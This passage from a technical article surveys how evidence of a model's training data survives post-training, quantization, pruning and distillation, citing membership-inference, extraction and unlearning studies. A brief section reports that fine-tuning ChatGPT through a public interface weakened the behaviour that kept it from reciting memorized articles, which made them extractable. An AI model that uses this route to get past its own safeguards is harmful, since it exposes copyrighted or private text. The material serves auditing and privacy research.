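Four of the seven exceptions still gave strong evidence, with p-values between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ for three OLMo models and $5\times10^{-6}$ for one Pythia model. The test effectively missed the other three, all Pythia models, which had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. All four Pythia exceptions had only 1.4 billion weights.

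The three models that escaped detection were much worse at predicting pretraining text than the models they came from, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 nats per token compared with about 3. A rise from 3 to 4.5 means the model gives a typical token less than a quarter of its former probability. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that in these cases the developer avoided detection only by seriously damaging the model.

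That is a reasonable conclusion for a general-purpose model, but loss on pretraining text is an imperfect measure of usefulness. One of the three is called fin-pythia-1.4b, and a model specialized in finance could predict ordinary web text badly and still be useful. The researchers also scored only 100,000 texts for each Pythia model, so a larger sample might have revealed weaker traces in all three.

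The original shuffle also helps the test withstand fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning may make all Wikipedia articles less likely under the model, but this doesn't favour early texts over late ones because the articles are spread evenly through the original order. Fine-tuning still weakens the existing correlation, so the test needs more texts.

### Full post-training

Banaei and colleagues put both the treated OLMo 2 model and its twin through AI2's published post-training recipe, with the same data, order and random seeds. They used instruction tuning on about 860,000 examples, then preference tuning on about 370,000 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. After each stage, they scored the original documents again as plain text, without chat formatting. The last column gives the sample size needed for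 80% power at the 5% level, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Stage | Effect (nats per token) | Share of original effect | Standard deviation | Standardized effect | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.0309 | 0.71 | 0.767 | 13 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.0239 | 0.65 | 0.731 | 15 |
| Preference tuning | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.0343 | 0.58 | 0.708 | 19 |
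| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.0355 | 0.55 | 0.697 | 21 |

The average effect survives further training surprisingly well. Oddly, it recovered after preference tuning, and Banaei and colleagues don't explain why. The standard deviation also rose at that stage, which would happen if preference tuning had made the model's log-likelihoods more extreme in general.

Detectability fell more than the average effect because it also depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. By the end of post-training, the average effect had fallen by 11% and the standard deviation had risen by 15%, which reduced the standardized effect to 77% of its original value. The number of pairs needed to detect the effect depends on the square of the standardized effect, so it rose from 13 to 21.

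The pairs that showed the strongest effect before post-training were often not those that showed it afterwards. If post-training had shrunk every difference by the same factor, the standardized effect would not have changed. The correlation between a pair's difference before and after was 0.59 for instruction tuning alone and 0.32 by the end of post-training, so the original differences account for only about a tenth of the final variation between pairs (0.32² ≈ 0.10). A likely cause is that the treated model and its twin started post-training with slightly different weights and then drifted apart in ways that favoured some documents over others by chance.

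Post-training weakened detection most for short documents. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for arXiv papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. Posts had been easy to classify because their scores varied so little. If post-training added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats to every document's score, the estimated standard deviation would more than double for posts, from 0.010 to 0.022 nats, but rise only from 0.028 to 0.034 for papers. Added noise can't explain why papers became slightly easier to detect, so post-training must also have changed their scores in some other way.

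Evidence of membership survived post-training better for documents that the model had seen several times. When the researchers included these documents, the standardized effect rose from 0.45 to 0.50 over the whole of post-training, and the share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7.3% to 9.1%. The effects of repeated documents were large but had varied widely, and post-training reduced that variation more than it reduced the effects.

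The data-order test gave similar results for a larger model, OLMo 2 7B. The p-value against the order of its main pretraining stage was $5\times10^{-15}$ before post-training and $3\times10^{-14}$ after all three post-training stages, so the underlying correlation fell by only about 3%. An outside developer's further instruction fine-tuning of the finished assistant raised the p-value to $2\times10^{-7}$, equivalent to losing roughly a third of the correlation. Reinforcement learning again had little effect, as another version with extra reinforcement learning had a p-value of $2\times10^{-14}$.

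### Why a real audit would be harder

The figure of 21 pairs depends on a reference model that no outside auditor will have. Banaei and colleagues gave the twin exactly the same post-training as the treated model, so most changes in style and formatting affected both and cancelled out. An auditor who compares a finished assistant with somebody else's model will also pick up differences between the two post-training recipes. Banaei and colleagues did not measure how many pairs that auditor would need. Their earlier comparison gives some idea of the increase, because using a checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference raised the number of pairs needed from 13 to 87.

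If the developer has also released the base model, the version before post-training, the auditor should test that first. The auditor would still need evidence that the assistant came from the base model. The data-order test can supply it if the developer discloses the order of the training data.

How long the effect lasts may also depend on the training recipe. Reinforcement learning ran for only a few thousand steps, at a learning rate about 150 times lower than at the start of mid-training, so it had little opportunity to overwrite anything. Developers of reasoning models may use much more reinforcement learning. The model also had only a billion weights. In tests by Shi and colleagues, which cover data from all training stages, detection generally improved with size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. The average AUC of the zlib ratio rose from 0.63 at 1 billion weights to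 0.70 at 13 billion, but only to 0.72 at 32 billion. A larger model may therefore start with a stronger signal, but no comparable experiment shows how much of it post-training would remove.

### Texts used only in post-training

A text that first appears during post-training may leave a strong trace or almost none, depending on how the developer uses it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two ways of training a model with 7 billion weights on problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Supervised tuning raised the AUC of the plain loss test from 0.49 to 0.66 after one pass and 0.91 after two. For reinforcement learning, the researchers mixed 64 of the problems into a set of 640 prompts and held back another 64 for comparison. Tests based on likelihood could detect little after this training.

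Supervised tuning on a benchmark problem trains the model to reproduce a written solution, which directly raises that solution's probability. In reinforcement learning on the same problem, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward if the final answer is right. It never trains on the benchmark's solution, so there is no particular reason to expect that solution's probability to rise.

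Reinforcement learning did seem to change how well the model performed. After training, the model answered 17.0% of the practised problems correctly and 8.8% of the others, a gap of 8.2 percentage points compared with 0.9 before. An auditor could look for such a gap using only the model's answers. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so a benchmark would need many more problems. The practised and unpractised problems would also have to be equally hard.

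Reinforcement learning may also conceal earlier training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that benchmark questions used in supervised tuning became much harder to detect after brief reinforcement learning. They scored answers that the model generated itself, while Banaei and colleagues scored fixed documents from an earlier stage, so the finding doesn't contradict their OLMo 2 results.

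*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) is more encouraging for auditors. It reports that open models readily reproduce data from their own post-training, including reinforcement learning. The paper counts outputs that are close in meaning to a training example, and estimates that comparing the wording would have found at most a tenth as much. This looser standard catches copies with trivial changes, but it could also count a familiar kind of mathematics problem that the model produced without having trained on that example. An auditor would therefore need to run the same comparison on similar examples that the developer didn't use.

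The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with the weak likelihood signal for MATH-500. One possible explanation is that some of the reproduced problems also appeared in an earlier stage, where the model trained on their text.

### Memorized passages in assistants

Post-training affects verbatim extraction differently from the statistical tests because it changes how a model responds to a prompt as well as the probabilities it gives to existing text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, but a chat model may summarize a passage, comment on it or refuse to continue it, even if the passage is still stored in its weights. Cooper notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the standard method of prompting with the opening of a passage tends to fail on chat models for this reason.

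Further fine-tuning can make memorized training text extractable again. Cooper describes earlier experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. Only matches of at least 50 tokens counted. The model had learned the articles in its original training, and the fine-tuning mainly weakened the behaviour that had kept it from reproducing them.

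*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compares how much text from the same books three versions of Llama 3.1 405B reproduce. The base model reproduced a great deal, the instruction-tuned version reproduced far less, and fine-tuning on a writing task reversed much of that drop. The paper concludes that post-training hides memorized text without removing it.

The general conclusion is probably right, but the paper's five-word matches overstate how much memorized text fine-tuning recovers. Fine-tuning can produce more of these matches without any recall, by making a model better at turning a plot summary into prose. Cooper points to one of the paper's control experiments, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories and tested on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The share of the novel counted as memorized rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest passage the model reproduced in one attempt stayed at 18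 words.

Other results in the paper are much harder to dismiss. The longest passage that any fine-tuned model reproduced in a single attempt was more than 460 words, and Cooper accepts passages that long as genuine extraction. An auditor who can't extract a text from an assistant should therefore try the base model if it is available. With access to the weights, the auditor can also calculate the passage's probability directly, whether or not the assistant outputs it.

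## What remains after quantization and pruning

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Sometimes the quantized version is the only one they release. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) points out, for example, that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with their largest weight matrices already in a 4-bit format.

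### How rounding changes the outputs

The simplest method handles weights in small blocks and rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write this for $N$ bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over the block. If the largest weight in a block has size 0.08, the levels are 0.01 apart at 4 bits and 0.000625 apart at 8 bits. A weight of 0.013 becomes 0.010 at 4 bits, but 0.013125 at 8 bits.

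A weight symmetry changes several weights together so that their effects cancel. Rounding changes each weight separately, so the errors don't cancel exactly. In the two-neuron network described earlier, if rounding moves the first neuron's input weight from 2 to 2.1 and leaves its output weight at 3, the output at $x = 1$ rises from 6 to 6.3. A model and a copy disguised by rotation give the same outputs before quantization, but their weights round differently, so their outputs will generally differ afterward.

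More careful methods use a small sample of text to limit the damage. AWQ finds which inputs to each weight matrix are largest on the sample and reduces the rounding error in the weights that multiply them. GPTQ rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. On Llama-2-7B, 4-bit AWQ raises perplexity from 5.47 to 5.60, which is an increase in loss of 0.023 nats per token. That is about as much as a document gained from one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. Quantization lowers the scores of members and non-members alike, so most of this increase would cancel within a matched pair, but the part that varies from text to text could hide a membership effect.

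### Memorized passages at 8 and 4 bits

*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, July 2026) measured how much memorized text survives quantization in three Pythia models. Sasi sampled 64-token sequences from published lists of Pile text that each model is known to have memorized, prompted the model with the first 32 tokens, and counted a success only if greedy decoding reproduced the other 32 exactly. The unquantized models reproduced 76% to 83% of the sampled sequences, so the table gives survival as a share of each model's own unquantized rate. NF4 is a common 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels. Capability is the original model's perplexity on Pile text divided by the quantized model's.

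| Model | Passages surviving at 8 bits | Passages surviving at 4 bits (NF4) | Capability kept at 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 97% | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 96% |

Quantization to 8 bits therefore barely reduces extraction. At 4 bits the result depends on the model, and Sasi concludes that the share of memorized text that survives grows with model size. Three models are weak evidence for this, especially since the share falls from the first to the second before it rises. The 410-million-weight model also lost the most capability. Across all eight of Sasi's 4-bit tests, which include two other rounding methods, survival correlates much more closely with how much capability the model kept than with its size. Larger models may well keep more memorized text because quantization damages them less, but this table is not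 enough to estimate a rate for a 70-billion-weight model.

Sasi also finds that quantization removes memorized text faster than capability. This is partly because capability is measured by perplexity, which is an average over tokens, while memorization is measured by exact match, which needs 32 correct tokens in a row. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 72% of passages would still match. In the 410-million-weight model, the average run of correct tokens fell from about 28 to 12, so many failed passages still began correctly. An auditor who calculates a passage's probability might recover some of this evidence, but Sasi tested only greedy extraction.

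The choice of 4-bit method can matter more than the choice of model. Kapelinski and Kreutz mixed 100 invented business emails into 3,000 real ones from the company Enron, repeating each invented email between 3 and 100 times. They fine-tuned five models on the mixture, quantized them, and checked whether each could complete an invented email's random 10-character reference number. Q4_K_M, a widely used format, rounds the weights without using any sample text.

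| Model | Unquantized | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 30.3% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.6% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 30.3% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

The last two rows come from a single training run each. The share of the unquantized rate that survives Q4_K_M is 76%, 15%, 45%, 53% and 80%, which again doesn't rise steadily with size. GPTQ was tested only on the 1-billion-weight model, where it also reduced extraction to zero. An 8-bit version of that model reproduced exactly the same records as the original.

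Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest that AWQ and GPTQ push rounding error into the parts of a model that their sample text rarely uses, and that these parts help to predict rare tokens. The error does seem to affect memorized numbers most. At the start of a number, AWQ changed the model's top prediction 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Q4_K_M, while neither changed more than 0.3% of predictions in the fixed wording of the invented emails. But using those emails as AWQ's sample text didn't help preserve the numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the error goes into parts the sample text rarely uses.

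### Membership inference on quantized models

Most studies find that quantizing a model to 4 bits weakens membership inference more than quantizing it to 8 bits. Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, tested five Pythia models on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At 8 bits, no AUC fell by more than about 0.2%. They describe this as a significant reduction in privacy risk, but it is only statistically significant. At 4 bits, the largest fall was for the reference ratio on the 410-million-weight model, from 0.671 to 0.604, which removed about two fifths of the test's advantage over guessing. On the 1.4-billion-weight model, the same test's AUC fell by only 2.4%.

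The reference ratio may have degraded most because quantization damage shows up as a difference between the two models. Quantizing the reference model the same way might help, particularly if its weights are close to the audited model's.

The effect of quantization on membership inference can vary widely between image classifiers. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight attacks and six quantization methods. The strongest attack on one classifier was right 89.0% of the time before quantization and 78.5% to 88.5% of the time at 4 bits. On another classifier, accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 55.0% and 67.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Members and non-members still had clearly different levels of prediction uncertainty after quantization in the first classifier, but those levels converged in the second. At 2 bits, most attacks were close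 to guessing, but some of the classifiers had also become useless. *Bits for Privacy* (2025) likewise reports up to a tenfold reduction in leakage at 4 bits and below, with a loss of accuracy.

*An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why coarse rounding can hide membership. Rounding leaves a finite set of possible models. If one of them has a clearly lower expected loss than the rest, training on a large dataset will produce that model with or without any particular example, so the model reveals almost nothing about that example. But a language model with billions of 4-bit weights has an enormous number of neighbours that are almost equally good, so a single document could still determine which of them training produces.

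In *CompLeak*, Li, Gao and colleagues did find more leakage when they attacked an image classifier and its 8-bit version together. Separately, the two leaked about equally, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.729 for the best existing attack. An attack that compared the outputs of both versions reached 0.983, and the share of members it caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was 81.0%, up from 3.4%. The comparison helped because compression changed the predictions for members differently from those for non-members. But their quantization method involves further training, which may account for much of the difference, so plain rounding might reveal less. Fu and colleagues also conclude that quantization can amplify leakage, but their 4-bit results show no meaningful increase.

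Extraction and membership inference can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. When Kapelinski and Kreutz applied AWQ to the 1-billion-weight Llama model, extraction fell to zero, but the AUC of Min-K% fell only from 1.00 to 0.97 when the non-members were synthetic texts unlike the training data. With unseen Enron emails as non-members, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.22, so the memorized records now looked less like training data than the unseen emails did. Neither comparison is fair, because random numbers are inherently harder to predict than ordinary writing. The canary test described earlier avoids this problem.

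Even with fair comparisons, greedy extraction and average log-likelihood are sensitive to different kinds of damage. If a single token narrowly drops from first place, greedy extraction fails, but the passage's average log-likelihood hardly changes. Conversely, each token in a heavily repeated passage may be so much more probable than the alternatives that rounding can't change which one ranks first, while rounding errors hide the faint trace of a document seen once.

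### An illustration for whole collections

Pooling can compensate for some of this noise. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average effect within pairs was 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Suppose that quantization leaves the average alone but adds independent noise to each pair's difference, also with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The combined standard deviation is

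$$\sqrt{0.0309^2 + 0.0309^2} \approx 0.0437$$

The standardized effect falls from 0.72 to 0.51, so by the earlier sample-size formula the auditor needs about 25 pairs instead of 13. If the added noise doubled, the auditor would need 61 pairs. If the added noise did not double but quantization also halved the average effect, the auditor would need 97.

These figures are only illustrative. The studies of quantization described above tested single texts, images or records rather than collections, so they don't show how large the noise is or whether it is independent of the original differences. The damage also varies widely between language models. In Sasi's tests, NF4 raised the average loss of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model by 0.04 nats per token and that of the 410-million-weight model by 0.55. If the damage to the smaller model varied much between matched documents, even a few hundred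 pairs might not be enough.

### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

Quantization can also strengthen the evidence if the developer has tried to remove it through unlearning. Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts, usually without harming its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after this kind of unlearning, and 83% when the unlearned models were then quantized to 4 bits.

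In one of their experiments, a model had been fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels. They gave it openings from the books and scored how closely its continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 |
| After unlearning, then 8-bit quantization | 12.4 |
| After unlearning, then 4-bit quantization | 75.6 |
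| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 |

Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge because unlearning methods that preserve a model's other abilities move its weights very little. If unlearning moves the weight of 0.013 in the earlier example to 0.012, both values round to 0.010 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 0.013125 and 0.011875, so the change remains. AWQ and GPTQ brought back about as much knowledge of news articles as simple rounding did.

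Newer unlearning methods try to prevent quantization from restoring forgotten data. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the changes from unlearning across the rounding boundaries. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits after unlearning with its own method. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score for reciting forgotten news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8.

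An auditor who has the full weights can quantize the model as a test. Quantization normally makes a memorized passage harder to extract, so a passage that becomes much easier to extract at 4 bits suggests that the developer trained on it and later tried to suppress it. The auditor should run the same test on similar unseen passages, because quantization can also restore general abilities that unlearning damaged. If nothing reappears, the developer may have used a more robust unlearning method.

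Rounding can erase light fine-tuning in the same way. Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned models with LoRA, which changed the weights less than full fine-tuning did. The unquantized models reproduced 23% to 28% of the reference numbers, but 4-bit quantization with either Q4_K_M or AWQ reduced this to zero. With a learning rate ten times higher, 25% survived Q4_K_M and 7% survived AWQ. Failing to extract data from a 4-bit model is therefore poor evidence that the developer didn't fine-tune on it.

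### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights, typically by setting the smallest ones to zero. Like rounding, this changes the outputs, and the developer often retrains the model afterwards to restore its accuracy. *GECKO* (2020) found that pruning alone made membership inference less accurate, but that retraining could make it more accurate than on the original model. This is unsurprising if the developer retrains on the original data, which exposes the model to each member again. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* also found that pruning in repeated rounds increases memorization.

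The increase doesn't always appear. Li and colleagues pruned an image classifier and then fine-tuned it. The AUC of the best single-model attack was 0.737 on the original model, 0.738 with 60% of the weights removed, and 0.701 with 90% removed. For language models, Sasi cites a study in which pruning reduced memorization. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer retrained the pruned model, and on which data.

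## What remains after distillation

Distillation produces a new model, whereas quantization and pruning alter an existing one. A developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. The student can pick up traces of the teacher's training data without processing that data, so an auditor who finds a trace also has to work out whether the student was trained on the data or picked up the trace from the teacher.

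### Three forms of distillation

In soft distillation, both models process the same text, and the student learns to give every possible next token the same probability as the teacher does. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $v$. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability.

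Hard distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes answers or continuations, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the training text. At each position, the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore trains on the kind of text it will later produce.

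### How a trace reaches the student

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), a paper on watermarks in classifiers and similar models, points out that a student copies none of the teacher's weights. Any watermark it inherits must therefore come through the teacher outputs it imitates. The same is true of traces of the teacher's training data, unless those data were also in the student's own training text or in the pretraining of the model it started from.

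Suppose Model B from the bakery example, whose training data included the village newsletter, is used as a teacher. After the words "The bakery on", it gives "Marrow" a probability of 0.002, while a model not trained on the newsletter gives it 0.0002. If the student's data contain another sentence that starts with "The bakery on", soft distillation will raise the student's probability for "Marrow" too.

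Each distillation step raises the student's probability for "Marrow" only slightly. Soft distillation pushes a token's raw score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, $p_T - p_S$, which is 0.0018 for "Marrow". Training directly on the newsletter would push it in proportion to $1 - p_S$, or 0.9998, which is more than 500 times as hard. Hard distillation gives the same average push as soft distillation if the teacher samples its text at random, because the teacher will generate "Marrow" in only about one of every 500 continuations. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probability for "Marrow" affects the student only if the student first generates "The bakery on".

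With enough training, small changes to the student accumulate. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the student's own text moves its confidence towards the teacher's. This presumably includes any extra confidence the teacher gained from its training data.

### Membership tests on students

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether attacks on a student model can identify examples from its teacher's training data. They took 11,000 instructions with answers from Dolly, a dataset that Databricks employees wrote in spring 2023, and randomly assigned half to the teachers and half to the students. They fine-tuned teachers from three model families (GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2) and distilled them into smaller students with six techniques, which include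 all three forms of distillation. They then used seven attacks on the students to try to distinguish 1,000 of the teacher's examples from 1,000 that neither model had trained on. GPT-2 and OPT are older than Dolly, so those students' pretraining data could not have included the examples.

The best attack's AUC on students ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation technique. It was highest for ImitKD, an on-policy technique. Smaller students leaked less. Across techniques and attacks, the average AUC was 0.610 for a GPT-2 student with 774 million weights and 0.576 for one with 124 million.

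These students clearly inherited some membership signal, but too little to identify many individual examples. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacks identified on average 7.4% of members in the largest GPT-2 student and 6.4% in the smallest, compared with 5% for random guessing. Hard distillation leaked the most at such strict thresholds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to teachers reproducing answers from their own training data, which the student then trains on.

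The teachers were also very easy to attack. Each was fine-tuned on only 5,500 examples, and the best attack reached AUCs of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.93 on the three teachers. By contrast, on pretraining text seen once, scores without a reference model had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.57 in the OLMo 2 experiment, so a teacher would have far less membership signal to pass on to a student.

One attack had an AUC of 0.98 on the GPT-2 teacher and averaged about 0.68 on its largest students. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between members and non-members shrank from about 3.0 standard deviations to 0.65, or 22% of its original size. The same reduction would shrink the standardized effect in OLMo 2 from 0.71 to 0.16, and the auditor would need about 240 matched pairs instead of 13. The auditor would also need an equally good reference model, which here means a second student whose teacher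 never trained on the disputed texts. This calculation is rough, and the real figure, which nobody has measured, could be much worse.

A comparison of published models adds little evidence. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, ran up to three attacks on each of 12 teacher–student pairs and found no consistent pattern in whether the attacks were more accurate on the teacher or the student. Most differences were not statistically significant, and in seven of the ten that were, the attack was less accurate on the teacher. But they chose the thresholds arbitrarily, and for some models the non-members came from a later and quite different source than the members. On one BERT student, an attack was right only 5.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that it was detecting differences between the two sources.

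### Recited passages

Verbatim memorization passes to students much less readily than general skill. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts. They used soft distillation on the same texts to train a student with 1.4 billion weights, and trained another model of the student's size directly on the texts. They tried greedy extraction on every text, with the usual 50-token prompt and 50-token target. The table gives the share of texts that each model reproduced, along with results from similar tests on two other model families.

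| Family | Student | Small model trained directly | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Qwen3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |

All the students had trained on these texts, but they reproduced far fewer of them than the directly trained models did. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the different training targets. Direct training pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 1, even when a small model can't predict it well. Soft distillation lets the student make an uncertain prediction when it can't match the teacher.

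In the Pythia experiment, the teacher recited 1,955 texts that the directly trained model did not. The student recited 18 of them (0.9%). It mostly recited texts that both other models could recite, which were unusually repetitive and predictable.

Another of their experiments comes closer to an auditor's question. They removed from the student's data the 706 texts it had recited, kept the same teacher, and distilled again. The new student recited only four texts, all of them new, which implies that it could not recite any of the 706, although its teacher had trained on all of them.

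Hard distillation can still pass recited text to a student. Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each text, had it write the rest by greedy decoding, and trained a student on the results. This student saw the original continuation only where the teacher recited it, yet it recited about 0.07% of the originals. These included 50 texts that the teacher could recite but a model trained directly on the original texts could not, 2.7 times as many such texts as with soft distillation.

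Greedy decoding may explain the difference. If the teacher gives a memorized token a probability of 0.6, soft distillation pushes the student towards 0.6. Greedy decoding always selects that token, so the student trains on it as though its probability were 1.

Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found a similar reduction in GPT-2 models fine-tuned on Dolly, although its size depended heavily on the technique. The teacher reproduced 65% of the tested answers. Models with 760 million weights reproduced 52% after direct training, 47% after soft distillation and 32% after hard distillation. A variant that minimizes the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, reduced this to 9%. These students also trained on the teacher's own examples, so the figures do not measure inheritance alone.

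Zhang and colleagues kept the two sets of examples separate and report that students memorized 11.35% of the same samples as their teachers. This figure is the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens, out of a maximum of 32. That number could be small, so the figure is not the share of the teacher's memorized passages that a student can recite.

They also found that the kinds of task with the most memorization had some of the weakest membership signals. Students reproduced the most tokens in classification and in questions about a supplied passage, but membership tests on these tasks had AUCs below 0.60, compared with close to 0.90 for creative writing. One possible reason is that a model can often copy an answer from the supplied passage without having seen that answer before.

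### Records used in on-policy distillation

The strongest results on students concern different data, the records the developer used during distillation. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of on-policy distillation in which each record is a problem with a reference answer. The student receives only the problem and writes its own solution. The teacher also receives the reference answer and uses it when assigning probabilities to the student's text.

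The usual membership inference tests do badly after distillation because training never directly raises the probability of the reference answer. For one student model trained on mathematics problems, a test based on the loss on that answer had an AUC of 0.516, where 0.5 is chance. The same problem arose with reinforcement learning.

Lu and colleagues therefore score text that the student writes. For each record they have the student write eight solutions, this time with the reference answer in the prompt. They compare each token's probability with the highest that any of eight reference models gives it:

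$$d_t = \log p_S(y_t) - \max_{k}\,\log p_{R_k}(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $R_1, \dots, R_8$ are models distilled in the same way but without the tested records. The membership score is the average gap over the tokens, with negative gaps first multiplied by 0.04. If the student assigns one token a probability of 0.30 and the highest reference probability is 0.20, the gap is +0.41. If those probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60 for another token, the gap is −0.18 and counts as −0.007, so the two tokens average 0.20.

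The researchers tested 15 students on mathematics, medical questions and programming. The new test had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older attack on each student. When the older attacks also scored the student's own text, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from the choice of text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new test identified between 21% and 74% of members. A version that uses only the student's most probable next token, and no probabilities, had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85.

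These results are strong, but each student was trained on each record about four to eight times, judging by the numbers of training steps and records. Training with LoRA instead of updating every weight lowered the AUC on one student to between 0.65 and 0.79.

The test also can't show whether the hidden answers themselves leaked, because seeing the problems during training may be enough to make the student more confident on them. And it doesn't address what the teacher learned before distillation.

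### Canaries, watermarks and data order

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a canary, a data watermark or a data-order signal carries over from a teacher's training data to a language-model student, so auditors have no measured detection rate for any of the three.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on canaries. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on movie reviews or news articles that contained canaries, had it write a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and tried to detect the canaries from that text alone. Their best method fitted a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to the synthetic text and used it to calculate the probability of each canary. With 12 copies of each canary in the training data, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.74. Testing the fine-tuned Mistral-7B directly gave an AUC of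 0.91 to 0.999.

A canary had to occur roughly 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model. The text almost never repeated a canary word for word, and the evidence came from slight changes in which words occurred together.

The more random a canary was, the better the model memorized it and the less it influenced the synthetic text. For nearly random strings, the AUC from the text fell towards 0.5, probably because a model writing a movie review is unlikely to output a random string. Canaries that began with 30 words of an ordinary review and ended with improbable text were easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.76. So the random strings that work best in a direct test may be the least likely to reach a student through hard distillation. However, Meeus and colleagues did not train a language model on the synthetic text, and a student might pick up more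 than their simple word model did.

The data-order test suggests that generated text could carry a signal from a particular training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the probability of a model's text under related models that had trained on the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders. With only 640 tokens of text from OLMo 2 7B and two such models for comparison, the median p-value was about 0.001. A student trained on millions of tokens of a teacher's text might therefore inherit a trace of the teacher's run. But the main tests used fine-tuned descendants, which start from the original weights, so those tests can't show whether the order of the teacher's data would still be detectable in a student.

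The teacher's owner can also add marks to the teacher's outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) slightly alters the teacher's next-word probabilities and can detect students fine-tuned on the marked text. Such marks pass to the student more easily because they run through all the text it imitates. They are evidence that the student learned from the teacher, but not of which data the teacher was trained on.

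### Inherited or trained on directly?

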